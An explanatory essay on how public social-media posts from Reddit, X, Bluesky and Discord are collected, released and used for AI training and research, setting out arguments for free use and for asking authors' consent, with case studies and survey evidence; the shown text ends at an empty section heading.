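# Public social-media posts as training and research data: consent, licensing and what datasets teach

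## How public posts become datasets

Public social-media posts are messages that anyone can read on a platform such as Reddit, X (Twitter until 2023), Bluesky or Facebook, in some cases only after opening an account. People have written many billions of them since the mid-2000s. Others copy these posts in bulk, mostly to train language models or to study people, language or society. The people who write the posts, the platforms that host them, AI developers and researchers disagree about who may permit this copying and on what terms. Much of the disagreement depends on what a copied post contains, how it left the platform and in what form the copy is passed on, which people don't see when they scroll through a timeline.

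### What one post contains

A post that appears on a screen as a sentence or two beside a name is stored in a dataset as a record, which is a list of named fields. For example, a nurse might post "Third night shift in a row and the vending machine ate my last coins" on Bluesky, Reddit and X the same evening.

The Bluesky record is the barest. According to *Creating a post*, Bluesky's guide for developers, it needs only the text and the time. The nurse's app may add a language. If she were replying to someone, the record would also hold the addresses of the post directly above hers and the post that began the thread. The record's address identifies her, because it starts with an account identifier that stays the same when she changes her username. Likes are stored separately. When a colleague likes the post, the colleague's account gains a small record that points to the nurse's, so a collector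 who wants the number of likes has to gather and count those records. Follows work the same way. In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024) downloaded the public records of 5.5 million accounts in April 2024 and found 225 million posts, 740 million likes and 160.9 million follows, so posts made up about a fifth of these records.

Each Reddit record contains more information. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Reddit with a platform for AI agents, prints several records as a volunteer archive stores them. One is a comment from 1 April 2008. The record includes the text, the username, the community (or "subreddit"), a score of 6, the identifier of the comment it answers, and the time the archive fetched it, which was March 2015. The score is therefore the one the comment had in 2015, and if its author had deleted it in 2010, the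 archive could not have copied the text.

*The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) publishes a schema typical of datasets from X. It records each post's identifier, account identifier, time, full text, counts of reposts and likes, and, for a reply, the identifiers of the post and account it answers. Separate tables list who follows whom, which lets a researcher trace how a phrase moves from one circle of friends to the next.

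### Routes out of a platform

An API is a platform's official channel for programs to request its data. A program asks for an account and gets back that account's posts as records. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) collected 237 million posts this way, one account at a time.

Bluesky also offers a firehose, a live stream of every public event on the network. Each account lives on a server, each server streams what its accounts do, and a relay merges these streams into one. Anyone can connect without logging in, according to *Streaming data*, AT Protocol's guide to the technical standard beneath Bluesky. Balduf and colleagues recorded 279 million events from the firehose between 6 March and 30 April 2024. The nurse's post reaches every subscriber moments after she publishes it, and each subscriber decides what to do with it. The recommendation service in *Paper Skygest* (2026) checks each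 new post on a rented server and keeps only those that link to academic papers or contain at least three keywords typical of research announcements, so it would discard hers. If she deletes the post, the stream carries a deletion event, which according to Bluesky's *Jetstream* identifies the deleted record but doesn't include its text. The *Paper Skygest* service marks such posts as deleted in its database, but a subscriber who ignores the event still has the sentence about the vending machine. In 2024 the relay kept three days of events. Since August 2026 Bluesky (2026) has also kept a compressed archive of the whole network, which developers with an access token can replay from any point in the past.

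X dropped its flat monthly API plans in April 2026, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). It now charges half a cent for each post that a program reads and caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. Researchers had free access before the platform closed it off. The best-known dataset from that period is a complete day of Twitter, gathered on 20 and 21 September 2022 and described in *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023). The researchers split the day into 86,400 one-second jobs, spread them over 80 sets of access credentials, and started each job exactly ten minutes after its second had passed, so that every tweet had the same amount of time to be removed before collection. They collected 374,937,971 tweets from 40.2 million accounts.

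The nurse's Reddit post would probably enter a dataset by a different route, through a volunteer bulk archive. The first large one was Pushshift, which began collecting Reddit data from APIs, web pages and live streams in 2015 and published one file of posts and one file of comments for every month. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports 651.8 million posts and 5.6 billion comments up to April 2019. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *Utilities for Reddit Data Science*, Reddit cut off third-party API access in 2023 and Pushshift wound down. A successor, Arctic Shift, now collects new material, and Reddit users share the monthly files as torrents. Nobody has to approve a download. People who posted on Reddit can search Arctic Shift for their own username and file a removal request, but a removal there does not affect copies that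 others have already saved.

Archives of public posts can be incomplete. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used Pushshift's archive of Reddit for January 2023, which contains 36.1 million posts and 253.6 million comments. The paper warns that the archive may lack posts and comments that Reddit flagged as spam or that moderators or authors deleted before collection, as well as quarantined communities.

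Scraping means using a program to copy data from web pages instead of getting it through the official channel. A website can publish a file named robots.txt that lists which of its pages crawlers may fetch, but this is only a request, and nothing technical stops a program from ignoring it. Some researchers honour such signals even when they don't have to. For example, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) leaves out Reddit posts marked "not robot indexable", although its data came from Pushshift and the API, not a crawler.

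Scrapers can collect posts without visiting the platform. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) used search-engine results and calculated that a million posts would have cost about $5,000 through Twitter's API, $240 through Reddit's and $59 through a service that returns search results, though the search results gave a highly biased sample. Web archives are another source. In August 2025, Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, and that it would block the Archive from nearly everything but Reddit's front page (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, citing The Verge). X threatens to permanently suspend anyone who automates access outside its API.

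Under a paid licence, the buyer gets the posts and permission to use them on stated conditions. For small purchases, *XSifter* offers academics posts from the previous 30 days of X at $100 for the first 5,000 and $15 for each further thousand, while commercial buyers pay $25 per thousand. Platforms also sell AI developers access to their content in bulk.

In the last route, authors donate their own data. The nurse asks X for a copy of hers, waits a few days for an email with a zip file, and uploads the file to a project that collects such donations. The main example for X is the Community Archive. She can withdraw the file later. Her file also mentions people who haven't donated, so the project replaces account names with anonymous tokens before publishing it.

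### Forms of release

Whoever holds the posts then decides what to share. A full-text release includes the posts themselves, so users can read and search them, count words and train models without going back to the platform. Pushshift's files are full-text releases, as is the Internet Archive's collection from the Twitter stream, which Duderstadt and colleagues put at more than a billion posts over more than a decade.

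An ID-only release lists post identifiers without the text. Users send the identifiers to the platform's API to retrieve the posts, which researchers call rehydration. The practice grew out of Twitter's terms, which barred developers from sharing datasets of full tweets beyond a small allowance. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) reports that a 2011 collection for TREC, a series of contests in search technology, was the first to use this workaround.

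Sharing identifiers instead of posts leaves the platform and the author some control over access. If the nurse has deleted her post, its identifier returns nothing. The dataset therefore shrinks over time. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that losses are steepest on the first day and later settle at about 0.6% a month. Using the dataset also depends on being able to afford the API. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) describes rehydrating 10,000 tweets from a list of parliamentarians' posts before a change in Twitter's policy put the rest out of reach. At X's present price, refetching the complete day of tweets from 2022 would cost close to $1.9 million if every tweet still existed, and at 3 million posts a month it would take more than ten years.

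X still treats identifiers as the proper way to share posts, but two of its policy pages set different limits. *Restricted use cases* lets academics share an unlimited number of identifiers for non-commercial research and lets any developer give another party up to 50,000 full posts a day. *Developer Policy* limits academics to the number of identifiers that their research needs and X has approved, and it caps full posts at 500 per person per day. A careful researcher would presumably follow the stricter page.

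Releasing text on request is a middle option between publishing it openly and publishing only identifiers. *ElectionRumors2022* (2024) publishes the identifiers of tweets about the American midterm elections and supplies portions of the text to researchers who ask. Pfeffer and colleagues do something similar by inviting others to propose joint projects on their full day of tweets. TRACE, a project on transparent computational research, suggests publishing a hash of the complete data along with the identifiers. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and later users can use it to check whether refetched data matches the original.

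Other collections are not released. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses 114 million events that researchers collected from Bluesky's firehose over 56 days. They published only their findings, although they read Bluesky's terms as placing no privacy restrictions on collection. Readers therefore cannot rerun the analysis on the same data.

| Collection | Size | Form of release | Described by |
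|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, June 2005 to April 2019 | 651.8 million posts, 5.6 billion comments | Full text | Baumgartner and colleagues |
| Twitter stream, over a decade | More than 1 billion posts | Full text | Duderstadt and colleagues |
| Twitter, one day in September 2022 | 374.9 million posts | Identifiers; text through joint projects | Pfeffer and colleagues |
| Bluesky, 56 days in early 2024 | 114 million events | Closed | *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* |
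| Donated X archives | 5.4 million posts | Full text | Duderstadt and colleagues |

### One file, two uses

Developers train a language model by having it guess missing or upcoming words in a text and adjusting its internal numbers when it guesses poorly. This takes a great deal of text and little else. Pfeffer and colleagues mention two models trained this way on tweets, Bernice on 2.5 billion and TwHIN-BERT on 7 billion in more than 100 languages.

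Researchers, by contrast, usually narrow a large set of posts to a small one. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) examines how teenagers and parents talk about AI companions. The researchers collected 3.23 million posts from eight Reddit communities through Arctic Shift, then removed deleted posts, duplicates, bot posts and very short messages, which left 1.55 million. A keyword search reduced these to 10,780, and a language model identified 1,628 as relevant. A second model, whose judgement the researchers checked against human coding, then labelled each post by theme. This was research use, even though AI did most of the reading, because neither model was trained on the posts.

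The same file of posts can be used for research or for training models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, a third party has uploaded the *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, which contains every Reddit post and comment since 2005, and tagged it for both text generation and text classification. X tries to separate the two uses by rule. It allows academic research on public conversation but forbids developers to train models on its posts, with an exception for Grok, the model of its sister company xAI.

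### Who controls what

People who post on social media choose their words, decide whether their accounts are public, and can delete their posts. They have less control over copies of those posts, and on Reddit, moderators and the platform can also remove what they wrote. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) used data from Arctic Shift and found that 86,937 comments, a fifth of those relevant to its subject, had lost their text. Moderators or Reddit had removed 72,148 of them, and users had deleted the other 14,789. Another 8,148 comments came from people who had since deleted their accounts, but the text remained and the researchers kept it.

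The platform controls official access to its posts by deciding whether to offer an API, what to charge for it, and who may use it and for what. A change of price or policy can end a project midway, as happened with Pushshift and the collection of parliamentarians' tweets. Bluesky deliberately gave up much of this control when it opened its stream of posts to everyone.

The collector decides which posts to take, which fields to keep, whether to act on later deletions, and in what form to release the result. Berkane and colleagues had the full text of the posts they collected but published only identifiers and code.

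The remaining decisions fall to the dataset's user, who may have no connection to anyone else involved. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) fetched about 680,000 posts and 689,000 comments from Arctic Shift to estimate how much of Reddit is now machine-written. It never requested usernames, and it discarded the text as soon as each item had a score. Another user could have obtained the usernames and text from the same archive and kept them.

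## The case for free use of public posts

None of the collectors described so far asked authors for permission, except the project that takes donated archives. Some collectors say they did not need to, and open-web advocates, AI developers and some legal scholars agree.

Supporters of free use generally argue that the author of a public post chose to show it to everyone, and that people have always been free to read, count and index what others publish, by hand or by machine. They see training a language model as a kind of reading. They add that requiring permission would mostly strengthen the platforms and the few companies rich enough to pay them, while small developers, researchers and archives would go without the data. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and not all supporters accept every one.

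### The author chose to publish

Rich Skrenta runs Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages into a free public archive since 2007. Reisner (2025), in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, quotes him as saying that you shouldn't have put your content online if you "didn't want it to be on the internet".

Researchers make the same argument more politely. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1.6 billion Bluesky posts from 25 million accounts to test how well language models spot rude, intolerant and threatening messages. In their ethics appendix, they assume that users know their data is public and infer that the posts "are not of privacy concerns", but they acknowledge that users might not know about research use. That acknowledgement weakens the inference. The nurse who complained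 about a vending machine knew that strangers could read her post. If she didn't know that a university might store it with 1.6 billion others, her decision to publish is weak evidence that she wouldn't mind. Bluesky users who objected to a dataset of their posts in 2024 made much the same point. Chou and colleagues did take some care. They sent only the text, without names or handles, to the companies whose models they tested, and they republished nothing.

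The case for free use is weaker for older posts. Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti (2026), in *Testimole-Conversational*, scraped some 558 million messages that Italians wrote on discussion boards between 1996 and 2024. Someone who posted in 1997 could hardly have taken language models into account. The second-largest forum in the collection, alfemminile, covers topics including pregnancy and menstruation. The researchers replaced usernames with numbers and assumed that people had followed forum rules against sharing personal information, but they concede that some sensitive details will remain in the data.

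Defenders of free use reply that publishing has always meant losing control over what readers do next. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for the venture-capital firm a16z, Perault (2026) points out that a publisher can't enforce a notice forbidding readers to summarise or quote a book. Anyone who wants more control can put up a paywall or not post.

This is a decent answer to a newspaper, which runs its own website, but someone who posts on Reddit has no robots.txt to edit and no paywall to put up. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that many creators do not control the websites where their content appears. Perault also wants individual users, rather than platforms, to have a say in how others use their data, although he would leave developers free to ignore users' signals. This is a sizeable concession, because if authors should be able to object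 after they post, then posting doesn't settle whether others may use their posts.

### Reading and counting have been free

The law professor James Grimmelmann (2016) summed up American copyright law as "reading by robots doesn't count". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recounts the history in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026). Copyright owners sued over search engines, as they had over photocopiers and video recorders, and courts held that copying a work to index or analyse it is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

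*Fair Learning* (Lemley and Casey, 2021) gives a good example of why copying for research seems harmless. To find out when English speakers began to say "robot" instead of "automaton", someone has to copy as many texts from the period as possible and search them. Nobody reads the copies for pleasure or sells them. Most research use of posts works the same way, including the study of how teenagers and parents talk about AI companions. The claim that such copying is allowed is therefore fairly solid for research, at least as an account of American practice. It would be an overstatement to say it is always allowed, since the freedom rests on lawsuits that owners lost, and Lemley and Casey were already warning in 2021 that courts had become less predictable.

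Advocates of the open web fear that platforms will now undo it. They point mainly to the suit Reddit brought in October 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search engine, and three companies that sell scraped data. Reddit blocks unapproved scrapers from its site. According to its complaint, the three companies instead took Reddit's text from Google's results pages, using programs disguised as human users, and went through almost three billion of those pages in two weeks. Reddit argues that this broke the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks.

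Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), argues that an open web "must mean a programmable web of some sort". Reddit's terms leave ownership of posts with the people who wrote them, so in his view Reddit is suing over copyrights it doesn't hold. Perplexity finds posts and links to them, much as a search engine does. If that counts as bypassing access controls, Masnick argues, search engines and archives are at legal risk too.

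The suit fits Masnick's argument better than a training case would, because it concerns looking posts up. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*, Perplexity said on the day of the suit that it has never trained AI models on content. Masnick notes, however, that it has released modified versions of other companies' open models.

Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* reports that Perplexity's top lawyer, speaking as a Reddit user, said of Reddit's licensing, "That's not necessarily the rights that I provided". An author could make the same argument about ownership against Perplexity's use of their posts.

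Search also differs from training in that search engines sent readers back to the sites they copied. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues that AI developers' demand for text has ended that exchange. Perault replies that AI tools can send traffic too, and that being in the training data makes a publisher easier to discover. Shops and newspapers may well want that. The nurse seems to gain little from it, though she didn't gain much from Google either.

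### Training as reading

OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has learned through long study and can explain things without storing the books in her head. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) called the principle the "freedom to learn". Skrenta went further, telling The Atlantic that "The robots are people too", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

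The comparison is partly right, because the finished model can work without the file of posts. Lemley and Casey add that training a text generator requires examples of how people string words together, and that the particular merits of anyone's prose don't matter for this purpose. OpenAI admits that models sometimes repeat training text word for word, but calls this a failure that is more likely when the same text appears on many websites. A model is therefore more likely to repeat a joke that thousands of people have pasted into Reddit than the nurse's complaint.

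Brauneis (2024) raises two objections in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*. The first is that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for the works they learn from. This applies much more to books than to posts, which people read for free or in return for seeing advertisements. The second applies fully to posts. Copyright law leaves reading alone partly because people can read only so much (nobody can read 558 million forum messages), and training probably exceeds that limit. A collector must also make and keep a complete copy before training a model, which a person scrolling through a forum doesn't do.

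*Unfair Learning* (2025) objects that if learning excuses mass copying by a machine, it should also excuse mass copying by a person, and then hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work. Lemley and Casey had already accepted part of this argument. They admit that a person who copied as many songs as a music model does would face serious consequences, and they think the law should also be more lenient with people who copy a work only for its ideas. They don't extend that leniency to copying for the sake of expression, as when someone trains a model to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

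Most training on posts falls on the permitted side of that line, since it uses far more posts than imitating one person would take. But the line is blurry, because the way people write can be part of what makes their posts valuable. Rinaldi and colleagues recommend their forum messages for training partly because the Italian in them is direct, informal and conversational. A model trained to sound like one person's account would clearly cross the line.

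In a September 2025 essay for Techdirt, Masnick saw "a world of difference" between adding a site to a huge training corpus and asking a tool to look at one page. He thought it reasonable for some sites to block crawlers that collect training data, but worried that the blocks would also keep everyone else out.

### Who can pay

There is good evidence for the worry that restricting access to public posts hinders research and archiving. Chou and colleagues chose Bluesky after Twitter, now X, restricted access to its posts in 2023. Collecting as much data from X would cost $8 million at its present price. The New York Times has followed Reddit in blocking the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI*. In June 2026, EFF warned that proposed internet standards would let website operators veto archiving, research and tools for people with disabilities.

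Payment would do little for small authors. Masnick thinks that even Techdirt's 80,000 articles are worth very little to a developer that trains on billions of documents. A single post must be worth almost nothing. Lemley and Casey argue that a training set has so many owners that a duty to license every work would stop developers from using the works, and nobody would get paid.

OpenAI also argues on behalf of small firms. It told the White House that Europe's opt-out rules for rights holders make access to data less predictable, particularly for newcomers with limited budgets. Its own conduct is a better argument for free use. In May 2024 it said that it did not pursue paid partnerships for purely public information, but that year Reddit signed licences worth $203 million with companies including OpenAI and Google, Bloomberg Government reports. Perhaps OpenAI was paying for orderly access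 or legal safety. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* suggests similar motives for AI companies' deals with news publishers, which have reached $3 billion in commitments. Whatever its reason, OpenAI could afford a licence that a university laboratory could not. Complaints about this kind of gatekeeping have also led to antitrust counterclaims against Reddit.

Free use also favors companies with the most computing power, however. A hobbyist and Google may both download the same archive, but only Google has the computers to train a leading model on it. Common Crawl's files have gone into thousands of AI models, according to PPC Land, and the companies behind those models owed the people who wrote the text nothing. Lemley and Casey expected courts to see this as multinationals free riding on small, sympathetic owners. a16z also has a stake, because the start-ups it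 backs would get the data without paying. Some open-web advocates see a different danger. Dash (2026) accuses the "tycoons of Big Tech" of trying to control or destroy what is left of the open web.

EFF replies that licensing would make the imbalance worse, because only the largest companies can negotiate deals covering millions of works, and that governments have better tools than copyright for protecting workers. Perault proposes public pools of data that small developers could use. These are good replies to platforms that want to sell licences, but they are weaker against a rule that lets authors decide and charges nobody. The difficulty with that rule is the work of asking authors for permission.

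### After the release

A published dataset is very hard to take back. Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but does not change the old files.

*Testimole-Conversational* shows how easily conditions on use can fail. Its ethics section says the researchers plan to share the data only with other researchers, case by case, under a non-commercial licence, but its introduction gives a Hugging Face address where the files are "currently available". If people downloaded them before the request form existed, the conditions apply only to those who came later. The numbers that replace usernames also link all of a person's posts on a forum, so one revealing message could identify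 who wrote the rest.

Defenders answer that the law should punish misuse, not restrict access. Perault would prohibit outputs that infringe copyright, and Lemley and Casey say copyright is the wrong tool for addressing harmful uses of AI. Punishing misuse works when the victim can see and trace the harm, as a newspaper can when a chatbot prints its article. But someone whose old forum posts help a stranger identify her may never learn which dataset was involved, and copyright rules were not designed for her situation.

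### What would have to be true

The position doesn't need every step in its strongest form. It does need most of the following to hold:

- People who post publicly either expect strangers to copy their posts in bulk or lose little when it happens.
- Neither platform terms nor the law, in the United States or in Europe, gives anyone a general right to forbid the copying.
- Models learn patterns from posts and seldom give back the posts themselves, or private facts about the people who wrote them.
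- Penalties for misuse can protect people after a dataset is out, even though nobody can recall it.
- Restrictions hurt small developers, researchers and archives more than they hurt the largest companies.
- Asking authors costs so much, or leaves out so many posts, that a permission rule would in practice be a ban.

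## The case for asking the author first

In November 2024, hundreds of Bluesky users told one collector that they had never expected strangers to copy their posts in bulk, that they strongly objected, and that he should have asked first. Some research ethics scholars had made similar arguments for years, and surveys suggest that most people agree, at least when asked.

### A million posts from Bluesky

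On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from Bluesky's firehose, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Each record held the post's text and time, details of attachments and replies, and the author's permanent account identifier. Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* reports that a tool for finding users by identifier was also available.

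*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes van Strien's description of the file, which listed training and testing language models as its first possible use, followed by research on posting patterns, conversations and content moderation. He ruled out automated posting, impersonation and extracting personal information, but he could not stop people who downloaded the file from doing these things.

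Many Bluesky users had just arrived from X, which had been sharing people's posts with its chatbot Grok by default. According to the same essay, a significant number moved for this reason, but it gives no figures. If that's right, Bluesky's users that month were probably more hostile to training than people who post elsewhere, so their reaction is a poor guide to what people in general think.

The replies ran from reasoned objections to death threats, and people put Hugging Face staff on shared blocklists. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan looked through the critics' profiles and found two distinct groups. The first was artists, writers and musicians, some of whom had written "no AI" in their profiles. The second was people who posted adult material, and Yan guessed that they feared losing the ability to delete it. Together they made up only 10 to 20% of the critics,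 and most of the rest posted about everyday life. Yan works in AI and ended up on the blocklists himself, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how ordinary the critics were.

Van Strien took the posts down within 12 hours and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection". He left the page open for discussion and, in the thread *Discussion about dataset removal*, suggested that people might decide for themselves whether to join such a dataset. The user who opened the thread, tobiasdrundridge, said the objection had nothing to do with law or copyright, but that it left "a bad taste in my mouth to be treated like a resource".

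Other people then made larger datasets, some to annoy the objectors. Dale, a developer, released two million posts with a nearly identical list of uses. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, sets of 8 million and 298 million followed within about a week, and Hugging Face hosted at least six more. The maker of the largest set told objectors that people who don't want others to record their posts shouldn't post.

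In the discussion *Opt-out form?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked Dale to let people remove their posts. Dale agreed to review removals that people submitted as edits to the dataset's files, with proof that the posts were theirs, but wouldn't make the edits for them. Objectors answered that hardly anyone knows how to submit such an edit. One pointed out that the file included posts by people who had switched on a Bluesky setting that asks other apps not to show their posts to logged-out visitors. A privacy professional replied that the setting covers only Bluesky's own app, as Bluesky tells its users.

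The objectors got rid of the one dataset whose maker was willing to listen, and much bigger ones replaced it within days. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disapproval alone will make collectors ask authors first.

### Two billion messages from Discord

Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) released a far larger collection in *Discord Unveiled*. Discord is a chat service made up of "servers", each a set of chat rooms for one community. The researchers listed all 31,673 servers in Discord's public directory, picked a tenth of them at random, and used the platform's API to download every message still there. They got 2.05 billion messages, dating back to 2015, from 4.7 million accounts. Bots wrote 17% of the messages.

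They took more care to protect identities than van Strien had. They replaced usernames with invented ones and scrambled the account numbers, including numbers that appeared inside messages. But each person keeps the same invented name throughout, which links their messages as the numbers in the Italian forum collection do. The procedure the researchers describe also doesn't remove real names that people typed to one another, and they concede that no method guarantees anonymity.

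The Discord dataset paper suggests using the data to study politics, moderation and mental health, and to build chatbots for particular subjects. On consent, it points out that Discord's terms, which every user accepts, count these servers as public. Elsewhere it calls Discord "semi-private", which seems closer to how people experience the platform. A person in a server sees a list of who is online and talks to whoever answers, even though any newcomer can scroll back through everything.

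After news of the release spread in May 2025, Discord told Gizmodo (*Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*) that the researchers had broken its rules by scraping without its written consent. Discord was objecting to the lack of its own permission, and nobody involved appears to have proposed asking the 4.7 million people who wrote the messages, many of whom were presumably teenagers. The repository hosting the files later suspended downloads at the request of the organisers of a conference on social media research.

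### Why "it was already public" may not be enough

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has the best-known account of what goes wrong in cases like these. In 2004 she proposed that privacy is a matter of "contextual integrity". People share information in settings such as a clinic, a school or a group of friends, and each setting has norms about how information should travel. A full description of a flow of information includes the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or the person's agreement. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom expects a specialist to hear of it but would be appalled if her employer did, because the recipient and the condition have changed even though the information is the same.

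On this view, asking whether a post is public or private is too crude. When the nurse complained on Bluesky about her night shift and the vending machine, she was talking to followers and perhaps to passing strangers. Putting her post in a dataset reveals no secret, but it changes two parts of the flow. Anyone who downloads the file now receives the post, and she can no longer delete that copy.

Michael Zimmer, who studies the ethics of online research, made this argument in 2010 about a dataset of Facebook profiles. Researchers had released the profiles of a class of students at an American college, with the names removed, and defended the release partly by saying the profiles were already public. Outsiders soon worked out which college it was. Zimmer objected that the student assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to the college's own network, so they may have seen pages that outsiders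 couldn't, and that students who showed a profile to classmates had not agreed to have it archived. He also argued that letting people read a tweet doesn't amount to letting researchers collect and analyse it.

Nissenbaum's theory allows some new uses of posts. She presumes against any flow of information that breaks an established norm, but defenders of the new flow can overcome that presumption by showing that it serves the setting's purposes, or wider values, better than the old practice did. Tracking an epidemic through tweets might well meet that test, but selling a list of people who tweet about being ill would not.

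A harder problem is that contextual integrity needs a norm to start from, and Bluesky had at least two. According to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, AI developers commonly take whatever they can read, while people on open social networks regard consent as a central norm. Bluesky's engineers had also deliberately built a stream that anyone could access. An observer could therefore say either that users broke no promise and collectors broke no rule, or that the users' trust was abused, and the theory gives no way to choose between these descriptions.

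The arguments on Hugging Face show where the disagreement lies. One user asked whether it would be fine to walk around a public place recording strangers' conversations. The privacy professional preferred to compare the posts with news footage of a person in a park, which the television station may keep. I think these analogies differ mostly in how much the recorder holds about each person. — 

The case for asking gets stronger as the record of each person gets longer, whether or not the posts were public. Collecting ten years of messages under one invented name is more like following a person around than catching a passer-by on a news camera for a few seconds. Van Strien's file was the least intrusive of the releases because it probably held only a post or two from most of the people in it. The Discord archive is much more intrusive.

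### Why some people accept research and refuse training

Some of van Strien's critics distinguished between research and AI training. One said that his collection script could be very useful to researchers with small budgets if it kept only posts from people who had agreed, but that this had nothing to do with training AI. It's hard to tell how common this view is, because none of the surveys discussed below asked the same people about both uses.

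Researchers combine the nurse's post with thousands of others to report a finding about night shifts. A company can train a model on posts and sell the text or images it produces, which may compete with the people who supplied the material. That matters a great deal to an illustrator who lives on commissions, but much less to the nurse.

Training is also harder to undo than research. When Meta began training on Facebook users' public posts, the Hamburg data protection authority (2025) told them that a later objection could prevent future training but could not remove the influence of their data from an existing model. A researcher who gets a similar request can remove the data and rerun the analysis, at least until the results are published.

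Other critics object to AI itself. They think the technology is harmful and don't want to help build it, even in a small way. Free-use advocates often reply that a single post is of almost no value to a developer, and they are right, since van Strien's million posts would have been 0.04% of the tweets used to train Bernice. But that doesn't answer a moral objection to contributing at all, and it also means that a developer loses almost nothing by leaving out an objector's posts.

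Another argument for asking first is that people may not have foreseen how their posts would be used. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which a panel of users and non-users hears evidence and decides on behalf of everyone affected. In its invented example, the panel refuses to let companies train on old images because nobody who uploaded them could have known that generative AI was coming. The same argument applies to old text, but it distinguishes training from research less than it might seem to, since most Twitter users hadn't foreseen research either.

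The distinction between research and training is also blurry in practice. Studying abuse on a platform often involves training a small model to recognise it, and one defender of van Strien's dataset pointed out that the feeds people scroll through every day run on machine learning. Someone who agrees to research but not to training may not have decided about either of these uses.

### What people say in surveys

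The most direct evidence on training comes from Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. They asked whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data, giving social media posts as the first example, "without explicit informed consent". Of 212 members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Of 76 academics and industry staff who work on AI, 64% said no and 31% said yes.

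These people were not a random sample. Loakman and Lin recruited them in 2025 through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people answer each other's surveys, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Most were European, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. They were also more pessimistic about AI than respondents to a larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. Only 10% of the public group expected AI to be good for society in the long run, against 17% in the Pew survey, and the gap among experts was wider. The true figure for the public is therefore probably below 90%. But only an enormous skew could turn an even split into 90% against 4%, and the practitioners' answers are striking because many of them would benefit from free data.

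The question's wording also matters. It groups posts with PDFs and YouTube videos, so some people may have had books or films in mind. It covers companies but not universities or hobbyists like van Strien's imitators, and it omits any downside of requiring consent, such as worse models or fewer small developers.

A larger survey points the same way. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that the Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Nearly three quarters had heard of Meta's plans to train AI on personal data, and 7% wanted it to use theirs. noyb, a privacy group that was campaigning against those plans, paid for the survey. The 7% also leaves out people who don't care either way, so it doesn't measure how many would refuse.

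In July 2016, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 current or former Twitter users recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. University of Colorado Boulder (2018) reports that 62% hadn't known that researchers sometimes use tweets. Most thought researchers should ask permission and wrongly believed that Twitter's terms already required it, according to the University of Kentucky. Before asking for opinions, Fiesler and Proferes told people that researchers usually don't inform those whose tweets they use, which is true but may have nudged some towards disapproval. Answers also varied a lot with details such as who was doing the study, what it was about and whether it quoted tweets.

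Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton tried to separate the effects of those details in 2019, using Nissenbaum's theory as a guide. They asked 350 American Facebook users to each rate how appropriate and how worrying the use of data would be in 35 short scenarios. The scenarios varied in the field of research, the kind of post, the purpose, the method of analysis and whether the person would know about it. Awareness made the biggest difference. People were more comfortable when researchers asked beforehand, and Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton concluded that notifying people would help too. This is better evidence than a single yes-or-no question because it shows which details change people's opinions. The results give some support to a weaker rule than consent, requiring collectors to at least tell people what they are doing.

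### What would happen if collectors had to ask

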